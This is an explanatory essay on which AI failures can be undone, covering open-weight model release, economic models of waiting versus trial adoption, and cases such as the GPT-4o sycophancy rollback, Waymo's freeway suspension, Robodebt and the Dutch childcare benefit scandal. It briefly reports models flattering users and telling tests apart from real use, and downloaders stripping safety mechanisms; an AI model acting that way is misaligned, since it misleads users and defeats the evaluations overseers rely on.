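# Which AI failures are irreversible, from released model weights to catastrophe

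## What makes a failure irreversible, and why trial and error depends on it

An AI failure is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it would take so long or cost so much that the correction comes too late to matter. Most public policy assumes that mistakes can be corrected afterward. Manufacturers recall faulty cars, legislatures amend bad laws and courts award damages. Whether governments can manage AI in the same way depends on how many of its failures leave time and means for a remedy, and some may not. Once an AI model is published, strangers can make copies that nobody can recall. A hospital may lose the ability to work without its software, and a law may gain supporters who block its repeal. The most extreme cases are AI systems that escape human control, a slow loss of human influence over institutions, and catastrophes that leave too few people, or none, to learn from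 them.

### Models, weights and who holds them

An AI model is a computer program that takes in data, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they run a very large number of examples through a network of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections, whenever the network makes a mistake. Once training ends, the weights are a very long list of numbers in a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

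Copying a trained model's files costs almost nothing compared with developing the model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

A hosted model runs on machines that its provider controls. Users send it requests over the internet, and the weights never leave the provider. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. There are arrangements in between, but whether a mistake can be undone depends mostly on where the weights are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for fitting access to a model's capabilities, lists what a host can do after launch: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. None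 of this works on a copy that someone else has downloaded. The holder can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. The holder can also leave out any filters that the provider runs around its model, such as those that block harmful requests, because they are separate software.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional". A company can later release the weights of a closed model, but it cannot take back weights it has already released. The document's view carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself. It also describes the benefits of openness at length. Outside researchers can inspect a model directly, clinics and firms can run it where sensitive data must stay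 on the premises, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. Releasing the weights brings these benefits and the loss of control together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models, drawn from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, greater customisability, local use, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor or moderate use.

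### Trial and error as a loop

Trial and error in policy is a loop in which someone tries a product or a rule, observes what happens, corrects what went wrong, and shares the lesson so that others can avoid the mistake.

Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, defend trial and error in regulating AI. Nobody yet knows the technology's long-term effects, so early rules may well aim at the wrong targets. In the first days of steam trains, they recall, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the exploding pressure vessels. They argue that waiting for certainty is also a decision, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. They reject the belief that society has only one chance to regulate, because people make the rules and can revise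 them.

This argument is hard to fault when it is about rules. It applies to the failures themselves only where a better rule, adopted later, can still make a difference. Correcting a rule about boilers protects the next trainload of passengers, but changing the rules on publishing weights does not bring back those already published. The case for trial and error therefore depends on every step of the loop working, and any of them can fail.

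A trial needs a limited number of people, a fixed period, and a worst outcome that the participants can survive. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) draws on work in the ethics of technology that treats every new technology as a social experiment, because laboratory tests never reveal everything that ordinary use will. Reactor meltdowns show the limits of this idea. Simulations cannot capture every earthquake or tsunami, there have fortunately been few real meltdowns to learn from, and nobody would allow more of them just to collect data.

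Observation fails when the evidence arrives late or never reaches the people who could act on it. The detection lag is the time between the start of a harm and the moment someone recognises it and traces it to its cause. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected in testing. A company that hosts a model can still monitor its use after launch, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, as Tse and colleagues point out. That developer therefore cannot spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

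Even good evidence may come too late for easy correction. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study a regulator who learns how harmful an activity is only after a private party has started it, when undoing it is costly. They apply this to company mergers, but many uses of AI present the same problem. Regulators also have trouble correcting their own rules, which tend to outlast the evidence for them because political agreement is hard to win and institutions prefer stability. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser acknowledge that their own proposal faces this difficulty.

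The last step, sharing the lesson, gets too little attention. A host that finds a flaw can repair the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but Tse and colleagues note that it helps only those who choose to adopt it. Governments and companies do not reliably learn from one another either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI across several jurisdictions, found wide disparities in safety practice among both developers and governments. A lesson also helps only people who have not yet made the same mistake, so it comes too late if every country runs the same trial in the same year, or if one country's trial affects all the others.

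Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

### Irreversible in what sense

Scientists use "irreversible" in different senses and often don't define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of "irreversible" or "reversible" and found that about three quarters did not define the term. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses.

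People who worry about irreversible harm mean a large and lasting change for the worse. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in another sense, because time runs one way. If a government builds a highway in May, nothing else will happen on that land in May, even if the government later tears the highway up. He argues that whether an act is reversible depends on how one describes it, and that no act is reversible if it is described as exactly this act at exactly this time.

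The objection is still useful, because it shows that anyone who calls something irreversible has to say what state people would want to restore, for whom, and by when. Buhr and colleagues found two usages that differ on this point. Some writers mean a terminal event, such as an extinction, that can never be reversed. Others mean a change that people cannot reverse on a timescale that concerns them, though nature might reverse it in ten thousand years. Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, applies the second usage to AI and counts a harm as "effectively irreversible" when nobody can restore an equivalent state within the time horizons of governance. That is the sensible standard for policy, because a remedy that takes eighty years is of no use to the people who needed it.

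Irreversibility is a matter of degree, with physical impossibility at one end. No one can revive the dead. Deleting every copy of a file is physically possible, but finding them all may be impossible in practice. An agency can rebuild a department it has closed, but doing so is slow and expensive, and whether the closure counts as irreversible depends on how long the agency's clients can wait. Sunstein also doubts that a clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible, and suggests asking what it would cost to reverse an effect.

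It also matters which thing is irreversible, since actions, harms and policies come apart:

- Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible **action**. If the model does nothing worse than sort holiday photographs, no harm follows, and the irreversibility is of no concern. Sunstein's comparison is the loss of a wisdom tooth.
- A death is an irreversible **harm**, and it can follow from an action that is easy to stop. A provider can switch off a hosted medical chatbot within minutes of learning that its advice killed a patient.
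- A **policy** is irreversible when nobody can repeal it in time to matter. A legislature may also repeal a policy with ease and find that its effects stay. Ending a subsidy for open-weight releases leaves the released models in circulation.

Failures also differ in who bears the loss. The loss may be total for a person who dies or whose reputation a fabricated story ruins, but the society around that person still has courts, newspapers and the ability to change its rules, so it can keep learning by trial and error. This does not make the death acceptable, and anyone who defends a policy of learning from such losses should explain why society could not have learned another way. Duseja distinguishes harms that a remedy can restore, irreversible harms that stay localized, and irreversible harms to a whole system. Systemic harms may damage the means of correction themselves. For example, a public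 that can no longer tell real reports from synthetic ones will have trouble noticing its other mistakes.

### Lost options and irreplaceable things

Beyond the trivial sense, Sunstein finds two serious ideas behind talk of irreversible harm. The first comes from economics and concerns lost options. Land with gold in it has value even when mining would cost more than the gold would fetch, because the owner can mine later if costs fall. Economists have built formal models of this option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. A government that does not know how bad a harm will be may reasonably spend money or accept delay now to remain able to prevent it later. Similarly, a company that keeps a model hosted for its first six months gives up the benefits of openness for that time but can still decide whether to release the weights.

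The other idea comes from environmental ethics. When a species of tiger dies out, people lose something that no sum of money and no other animal can replace, so it is wrong to describe the loss as a large cost. Sunstein adds that a thing without substitutes is not infinitely valuable. People often trade such things off, as parents do when they take some precautions for their children and decline others. The idea of lost options implies that decision-makers should pay a premium for flexibility, whereas the idea of irreplaceable loss implies only that they should recognise what kind of thing is at stake before they weigh it.

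Neither idea always favours caution, because every option in a decision can carry irreversible losses. Cutting greenhouse gases requires investment that can't be recovered, and it may push countries towards nuclear power, which has lasting dangers of its own. In AI, if a regulator delays a diagnostic tool that works, some patients may die during the delay. Flexibility isn't always desirable either. Sunstein mentions constitutions, in which a society gives up some of its freedom to choose so that it can live under firm rules.

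*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) grades cases between the extremes. Verbruggen defines reversibility as the ability to keep a system working and to restore it once it has stopped. It comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. His use of "irreversibility" is therefore stricter than one that includes effects that can be undone only at ruinous cost or delay. The degree of reversibility depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether a substitute exists for what was lost.

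Substitutability depends on whether people value a thing for its function or its identity. A city that loses a software supplier can use another that does the same job, but a family that loses a child cannot replace the child. Duseja's standard of functional equivalence works well for the supplier but poorly for the child, so the child's case needs Sunstein's second idea.

In Verbruggen's scheme, revocability is a property of actions. Once the degree of substitutability is settled, revocability can be measured by the cost of taking the action back. That cost changes with time, so the same decision may cost little to revoke in its first week and a ruinous amount after ten years. Some of the rise is psychological. Sunstein discusses an opinion by the American judge Stephen Breyer about officials who begin building before they have studied the environmental effects. A late study may change nothing,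 because people are reluctant to tear down what they have nearly finished.

### Four questions to ask of a failure

Bergen sets two conditions for calling a technology reversible. Society must be able to stop its further development and deployment, and it must be able to undo the undesirable outcomes. Nuclear power shows how far apart these can lie. A country can close its reactors, yet their waste will need keeping from people for somewhere between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. In plainer terms, stopping the cause of a harm is withdrawal, and restoring or compensating those already harmed is repair. Adding the detection lag and Sunstein's lost options gives four questions for any AI failure:

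1. Would anyone notice the harm in time?
2. Can anyone withdraw its cause?
3. Can anyone repair the damage?
4. Does it close off later choices?

Suppose a city uses a hosted model to screen applications for rent support, and the model wrongly marks some eligible families as ineligible. Each family sees only its own refusal letter. After eight months, someone at the appeals office compares the files and notices the pattern, but this is too late for families already evicted. Withdrawal is easy because the city can stop using the model that afternoon. Repair works for only some families. The city can pay the missing rent with interest, but the money covers only part of the loss for a family that lost its home in the third month and moved its children to another school. Even the size of that part may be unclear. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, remarks that outsiders can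 perhaps never know whether a remedy is enough.

Whether the city can change course later depends on whether it kept its caseworkers, which has little to do with the model. If it did, it can return to the old procedure right away. Otherwise, it must first find and train new caseworkers, and in the meantime it may have to keep using a system it knows is faulty. If the supplier had published the screening model's weights, every other office running a copy would also have to learn of the fault and stop using its own copy.

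## How irreversibility changes the choice between waiting and trying

Someone who does not know whether a new technology is harmful can wait for better information or try it and see. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s and found that waiting is usually worth more than it seems when one option is irreversible and more information is expected. Whether this holds for AI depends largely on where that information comes from, because some harms may stay hidden until people use the technology.

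### Option value in forests and factories

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In an invented example, the road is worth 10 if the city builds it now and 9 if it builds next year. The forest, if left standing, is equally likely to be worth 18 or nothing, and the city will learn which within the year. A planner who works with averages values the forest at 9, so builds at once and gets 10. A planner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 18 and otherwise build a road worth 9, which averages 13.5. The difference of 3.5 is the option value of waiting a year.

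This value depends on news arriving during the year, since otherwise waiting only makes the road less valuable. It also depends on the city being unable to restore the forest at no cost. If it could, it should build at once, use the road for a year and then decide, which is worth 14.5. Henry proved more generally that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974) independently reached the same result in the same year in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

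Firms face a similar choice. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most business investment can be delayed and is largely irreversible, since a company cannot recover the money it spends on a project. He and Avinash Dixit developed the idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which treats an opportunity to invest like a financial option. A firm that invests gives up the chance to decide later with better information, so the project has to earn enough to cover the value of that chance as well as its own cost.

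Later work found exceptions to this result. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise linearly. Larry Epstein dropped both assumptions in 1980, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) describes his main counterexample. A saver decides how much to put aside this year and will learn next year what return later savings will earn. Saving more now keeps more options open. If she doesn't mind her consumption varying from year to year, she saves more when she expects to learn the rate. But if she wants steady consumption, the prospect of learning leads her to save less and so keep fewer options open, because better information will let her divide her money better later, and she spends part of that gain in advance.

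In climate policy, the money sunk in abatement equipment favours waiting, while the long life of greenhouse gases favours cutting emissions early. According to Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, Charles Kolstad's numerical model showed that irreversible equipment reduced investment in abatement, but irreversible gases did not raise it. The likely reason is that a country that has emitted too much can usually compensate by emitting less later. The permanence of the gases matters only if the country would want to take some of them back out of the atmosphere.

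Narain and Fisher disputed this result. They defined the two irreversibilities differently, let emissions raise the probability of a catastrophe, and found that the irreversibility of emissions had the stronger effect. Narain and colleagues later argued that the known exceptions are special cases, and that several conditions other economists had treated as necessary for the effect were only sufficient. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a practical test: the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. This condition plausibly holds for most decisions about AI. But Kolstad's point still stands, because precautions also have sunk costs. A government that spends years building a licensing agency cannot recover those costs if the danger proves small.

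### When learning comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, they suggest that language models in secondary schools might be impossible to roll back even after it became clear that students were learning less.

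Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss, which depends on how likely the disaster is to strike now, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back afterwards, and how much harm that would do. The sectors with the least to lose therefore switch first, and the others follow as a disaster becomes less likely.

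In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best pace of adoption is slow. They let the new technology raise annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, set the damage at between one and five times a sector's output, and assume that half the sectors would be stuck with the new technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology grows at 3.8%. A more productive technology should be introduced more slowly in this case because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because its distant benefits are so large that a short delay reduces them very little. When the possible damage is smaller than a sector's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

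The figure of 40 years is an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how little anyone knows about the true parameters. The more important limitation is that their model assumes society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early adoption might teach something and leave that case to later work.

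### When learning comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only if people use AI. His model is small enough to work through by hand.

The model has two periods and one planner, who wants the best total outcome for society. In the first period, the planner chooses x, the share of possible uses that adopt AI, from 0 to 1. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. The technology is harmful with probability μ, in which case full adoption also causes damage d in each period, where d is larger than b. Partial adoption scales both down. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely. The discount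 factor δ, which is below 1, converts second-period gains into first-period terms.

Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. Full adoption earns b − μd on average in the first period and reveals the truth. If AI is harmless, the planner continues and earns b again. If it is harmful, the planner stops and earns nothing. The expected total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

and it is positive as long as μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, that ceiling is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%.

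Full adoption must also be better than not adopting at all. A planner who abstains learns nothing, so they enter the second period with the same μ and adopt then only if b exceeds μd, which here means a μ below 25%. In that range, adopting at once is better by (b − μd) + δμ(d − b), where both terms are positive. Above 25%, abstaining is worth zero, so full adoption is better up to the 39% ceiling. Plotted against x, the planner's total follows the higher of two straight lines, one for expanding after a quiet first period and one for giving up. The total therefore always peaks at one end of the range, so a partial trial is never best in this case.

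Learning changes the decision when μ is between 25% and 39%. At μ = 30%, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but the second period is worth 0.63 on average because the planner will continue only if AI has proved harmless. The planner should therefore adopt AI everywhere, despite the expected first-period loss, to find out whether it is harmful.

Now suppose the planner can expand adoption later but never reduce it. There are three possible outcomes in the second period:

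- With probability μx, AI is harmful and the planner knows it. The planner stays at x and earns x(b − d), which is a loss.
- With probability μ(1 − x), AI is harmful but nothing has shown. The planner expands to full adoption and earns b − d.
- With probability 1 − μ, AI is harmless. The planner expands and earns b.

Discounting these outcomes and adding the first period gives

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

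provided that full adoption is the right response to a quiet first period, as it is in the cases below. The first term is what the planner would earn by adopting x now and everything later without learning anything. The second term is the value of learning. It contains x, the chance of discovering harm, multiplied by 1 − x, the share of uses that can still stay clear of it. A tiny trial rarely reveals anything, and a full one leaves nothing to protect.

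Full adoption is now best only if μ is below b / (d + δ(d − b)), which is 1/6.7, or about 15%. Above that, the best first-period share is

x = ½ + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

At μ = 20%, the best share is about 69%. Starting at that level is worth 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for abstaining. If the planner could reverse the decision, full adoption would be worth 0.92, so losing the ability to withdraw removes more than half of AI's value, as judged before anyone knows whether it is harmful. As μ rises, the best share falls to 50% at μ = 25% and about 41% at μ = 28.6%. Above 28.6%, even the best trial is worth less than abstaining, so the best share drops immediately to zero.

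Some of these figures differ from those given by the formulas in the manuscript circulated in 2024. The manuscript gives the reversible ceiling as (1 + δ)b / (d − δb), or 61%, but the payoff on the same page implies a plus sign in the denominator, which gives 39%. Its formula for partial adoption gives 94% instead of 69% at μ = 20%, and its cut-off for abandoning adoption is 33% instead of 28.6%. The 15% ceiling is correct. The errors make it seem that a planner can be more pessimistic than is actually the case and still have reason to try, but they don't change the direction of the argument. The abstract of the version published under the same title in *Economic Policy* (Gans, 2025) still concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and more so if adoption can be reversed.

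In this model, "reversible" means only that the planner can stop using AI. The damage from the first period remains, and the 39% ceiling already includes it. If that damage consists of deaths, the planner is accepting an expected number of deaths in exchange for information, and averaging them against productivity gains is a moral choice that we cannot justify with algebra.

Whether Gans or Acemoglu and Lensman are closer to the truth depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory, but he expects such tests to work less well where AI interacts with human behaviour. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Regulators would learn little about harms of this kind from a moratorium without any trials.

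### How fast, how small and who decides

Gans's planner learns the truth at the end of the first period if adoption is complete, but many harms take longer to appear. If full adoption revealed an existing harm by then only half the time, the reversible ceiling in the worked example would fall from 39% to about 30%. If it never revealed the harm by then, the ceiling would be 25%, the point at which AI breaks even without any learning. A long detection lag therefore removes learning as a reason to try early, even when the planner could withdraw the technology quickly.

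Early results can also mislead. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models the short-run effect of an AI system as its long-run effect plus a random error, so a good first year is only partly reassuring. Guerreiro and colleagues also question how many people a trial needs. In their model, a limited release to a sample of users (beta testing) reveals much more than its size would suggest, whereas Gans ties the chance of discovery directly to the scale of use.

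This is the most important difference in the comparison. In Gans's irreversible case, with the same b, d and δ, a trial that covered 5% of uses and reliably exposed any harm would be worth about 0.21 even if the probability of harm were 60%, because if it revealed harm, only 5% of uses could not be undone. Under Gans's own assumption about learning, no adoption is worthwhile once that probability reaches 28.6%. Small trials that reveal a lot are thus better than both waiting and rushing. Gans's June 2024 commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also calls for small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

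Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of the company's Claude Mythos model designed to reveal risks before wider deployment. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), the venture investor Tewari models individual firms that fear locking themselves into a system that will soon be out of date, and reaches a similar conclusion. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Both arguments require that the trial stay small. A limited release of model weights does not stay small if one recipient shares the file.

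The least realistic assumption is that a single planner decides. Companies make most adoption decisions and bear only part of the damage. In the worked example, a firm that bore half the damage would adopt fully and irreversibly at up to a 34% chance of harm, while society's ceiling is 15%. A firm that bore less than a quarter would continue even after the harm was discovered, because its benefit would still exceed its own loss. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private adoption is too fast for the same reason, and that the most dangerous sectors may even adopt first if the danger falls on other people. A tax can correct the pace, but it has to differ between sectors when public and private damage do not rise together. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that where such taxes are impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record can be better than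 doing nothing.

Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may expect less harm than the rest of society does. Taxes on expected harm then don't work as intended, because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. Under the best policy in their model, the regulator either permits release or requires a limited trial. After a trial, it chooses between general release and withdrawal. The model assumes that developers are optimistic, which is reasonable for people who have chosen to build the technology.

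When several governments decide separately, the result can be too little experimentation or too much adoption. If the harm stays within each country, every government would prefer that its neighbours run the trial and share the results, so too few trials are run, a problem Gans mentions. If the harm crosses borders, the most optimistic government can decide for everyone. In the irreversible case, a country that puts the probability of harm at 10% would adopt fully, regardless of what neighbours who put it at 40% might prefer.

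### What waiting costs

Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against a possible harm before science has established its causes. Its strong form requires innovators to prove safety first. Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this version forbids every course of action, because inaction also has risks. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) argues against making precaution the normal rule for AI, because people discover how products fail, and how to fix them, mostly by using them. A rule written in advance may forbid harmless things and miss harms nobody foresaw.

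Gans's model supports part of this case. If learning comes only from use, a planner who puts μ at 30% and waits for a period will still put it at 30% afterwards and have the same reason to wait again, so a pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Knowledge also accumulates, so a lost year of experience may delay all the later improvements that would have built on it. Thierer cites J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation held back nuclear power and advanced aviation in the United States in this way. Precautionary rules may also be hard to remove. According to a 2017 Deloitte survey that Thierer also cites, 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

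The calculation also has to count in b the patients who die while a regulator delays a diagnostic tool that works. Even so, the losses from delay and from haste do not necessarily cancel out. A delay of one period loses the benefits of that period, but later patients can still benefit from the tool, whereas a harmful system that nobody can withdraw imposes its net loss, d − b, in every period that follows. The case for trying is stronger if the delay is long, if the benefits are large and well established, or if waiting would produce no new evidence.

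Thierer is closer to his opponents than his title suggests, because he accepts strict precaution for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life and limb. He gives autonomous weapons as an example. Read literally, any one of these criteria would be enough, and "irreversible" alone could cover a great deal of AI. He also wants critics to demonstrate a risk through cost-benefit analysis before they restrict anything. That is fair when a failed trial leaves time to respond, but when the trial is itself the irreversible step, critics may be able to demonstrate the risk only after it is too late to prevent the harm.

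### When the damage has no ceiling

The worked example set the damage at four times the benefit. Leaving b = 1 and δ = 0.9 and raising d gives these limits on the probability of harm:

| Damage d | Reversible: adopt fully up to | Irreversible: adopt fully up to | Irreversible: adopt nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 15% | 29% |
| 40 | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.47% | 0.13% | 0.30% |

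Each tenfold increase in damage cuts the tolerable probability by roughly a factor of ten. If d has no upper limit, then for any probability above zero, some level of damage makes adoption a mistake. This is true even if adoption is reversible, because the first period's damage happens before the planner can stop, and a successful trial can add at most 0.9. Acemoglu and Lensman note a milder version of the same effect, in which any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

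Setting d at infinity for human extinction, as some people are tempted to do, does not necessarily favour waiting, because waiting may also carry some small probability of extinction, for instance from a pandemic that better AI would have helped to contain. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, and the formula cannot rank them. The choice then depends on which option makes extinction less likely, which in turn depends on whether anyone does useful safety work during the delay. For very large but finite losses, Charles Jones, whose work on AI and extinction Acemoglu and Lensman discuss, found that the answer depends on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make them.

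Extinction also removes the original argument for waiting. The planner in Henry's forest gains from delay because a planner will still be around next year to use new information. Narain and Fisher modelled a catastrophe after which nothing people do has any value. They concluded that delaying an irreversible decision has no option value in that case, because nobody can act on what the catastrophe reveals. Restraint could still be right in their model, but for a different reason: lower emissions made the catastrophe less likely.

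## Which harms from present AI systems can be repaired

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on that scale. It has caused many smaller harms, and some are old enough that we know how soon people noticed them, whether anyone could stop the cause, and what happened to the victims.

### Stopping a system within days

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on a Thursday and completed it on the Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which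 took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's tests had missed the fault. Before the launch, the company tried the update on a small number of users, much as Guerreiro and colleagues would advise, and those users liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also measured whether users were happy, so it could hardly expose a model that was too eager to please them.

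Restoring the old version did not help people who had already acted on bad advice. In its account, OpenAI described better tests for future releases but no attempt to find these people. Sycophancy also persisted in chatbots. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that its Claude models were sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality.

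Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has been better at withdrawing a service than at fixing it. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its cars drove into closed construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco in 13 incidents (Parks, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). On 19 May 2026 the company suspended freeway rides. It also recalled about 4,000 cars over their software, but kept its service running on ordinary streets. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July. On 5 November three cars entered another closed stretch, and six days later California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

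Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy when it filed another recall in late November. Federal investigators are also investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations came after the update.

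Even if a fix failed, Waymo could quickly stop its freeway service, so the danger did not have to continue. Stopping also caused fairly little disruption. Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, and that passengers there could still travel by slower roads.

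### Paying people back years later

Australia and the Netherlands have both spent years trying to repair the harm from automated decisions about welfare benefits. Neither used a modern AI model. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic. The Dutch tax office used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents who received childcare benefit, as NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) explains. Both cases are relevant because a faulty AI model in the same offices could do the same kind of damage, and because few failures of modern AI have led to mass compensation.

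Robodebt compared people's benefit claims with their tax records. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme spread the income evenly over 26 fortnights, so the person appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, and the government demanded money back. The inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

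People noticed the harm fairly soon. The scheme began in 2015 and was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry's findings. But the government continued it until November 2019, and neither the ombudsman nor the appeals tribunal hindered it. The inquiry concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in 2017, according to the BBC's *Robodebt* article. So most of the delay came after the harm was detected, while people who knew about the problem tried to persuade those who could stop it.

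The government then cancelled the debts, refunded more than A$700 million and, in 2022, paid another A$112 million in a legal settlement. A refund may have almost fully repaired the harm to someone who had lost A$2,000 and could manage without it for a while. Others had sold their cars or taken out loans to pay. The inquiry found that at least three suicides had resulted from the scheme, and it was confident there had been more.

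Victims' lawyers later reopened the settlement because the inquiry had uncovered important evidence they lacked when they agreed to it. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million. About 125,000 people had registered to claim, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average payment is at most A$3,800. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says claimants who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

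Detection took much longer in the Netherlands, where the childcare benefit scandal became public only in 2018. From 2004 to 2019, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their benefit and made them repay everything they had received, sometimes over small mistakes. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes broken marriages and lost homes, and says that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

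When the Dutch government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected several thousand. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 and spent about €6.9 billion on the whole recovery operation, including just over €1.7 billion in direct compensation. These figures come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of the government's answers to questions from parliament. Judges had set the compensation agency a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and the agency had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. When members of parliament asked how many victims had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government replied that it could not give a number.

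The long delay made it harder to identify the victims. The agency turned away 14,805 parents at a first check, then recognised them as victims after a full assessment. It may also have compensated at least 20,000 people who were not victims, according to a report by the newspaper NRC described in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Officials had accepted parents' word that they had never received a warning letter, although records suggested that many had.

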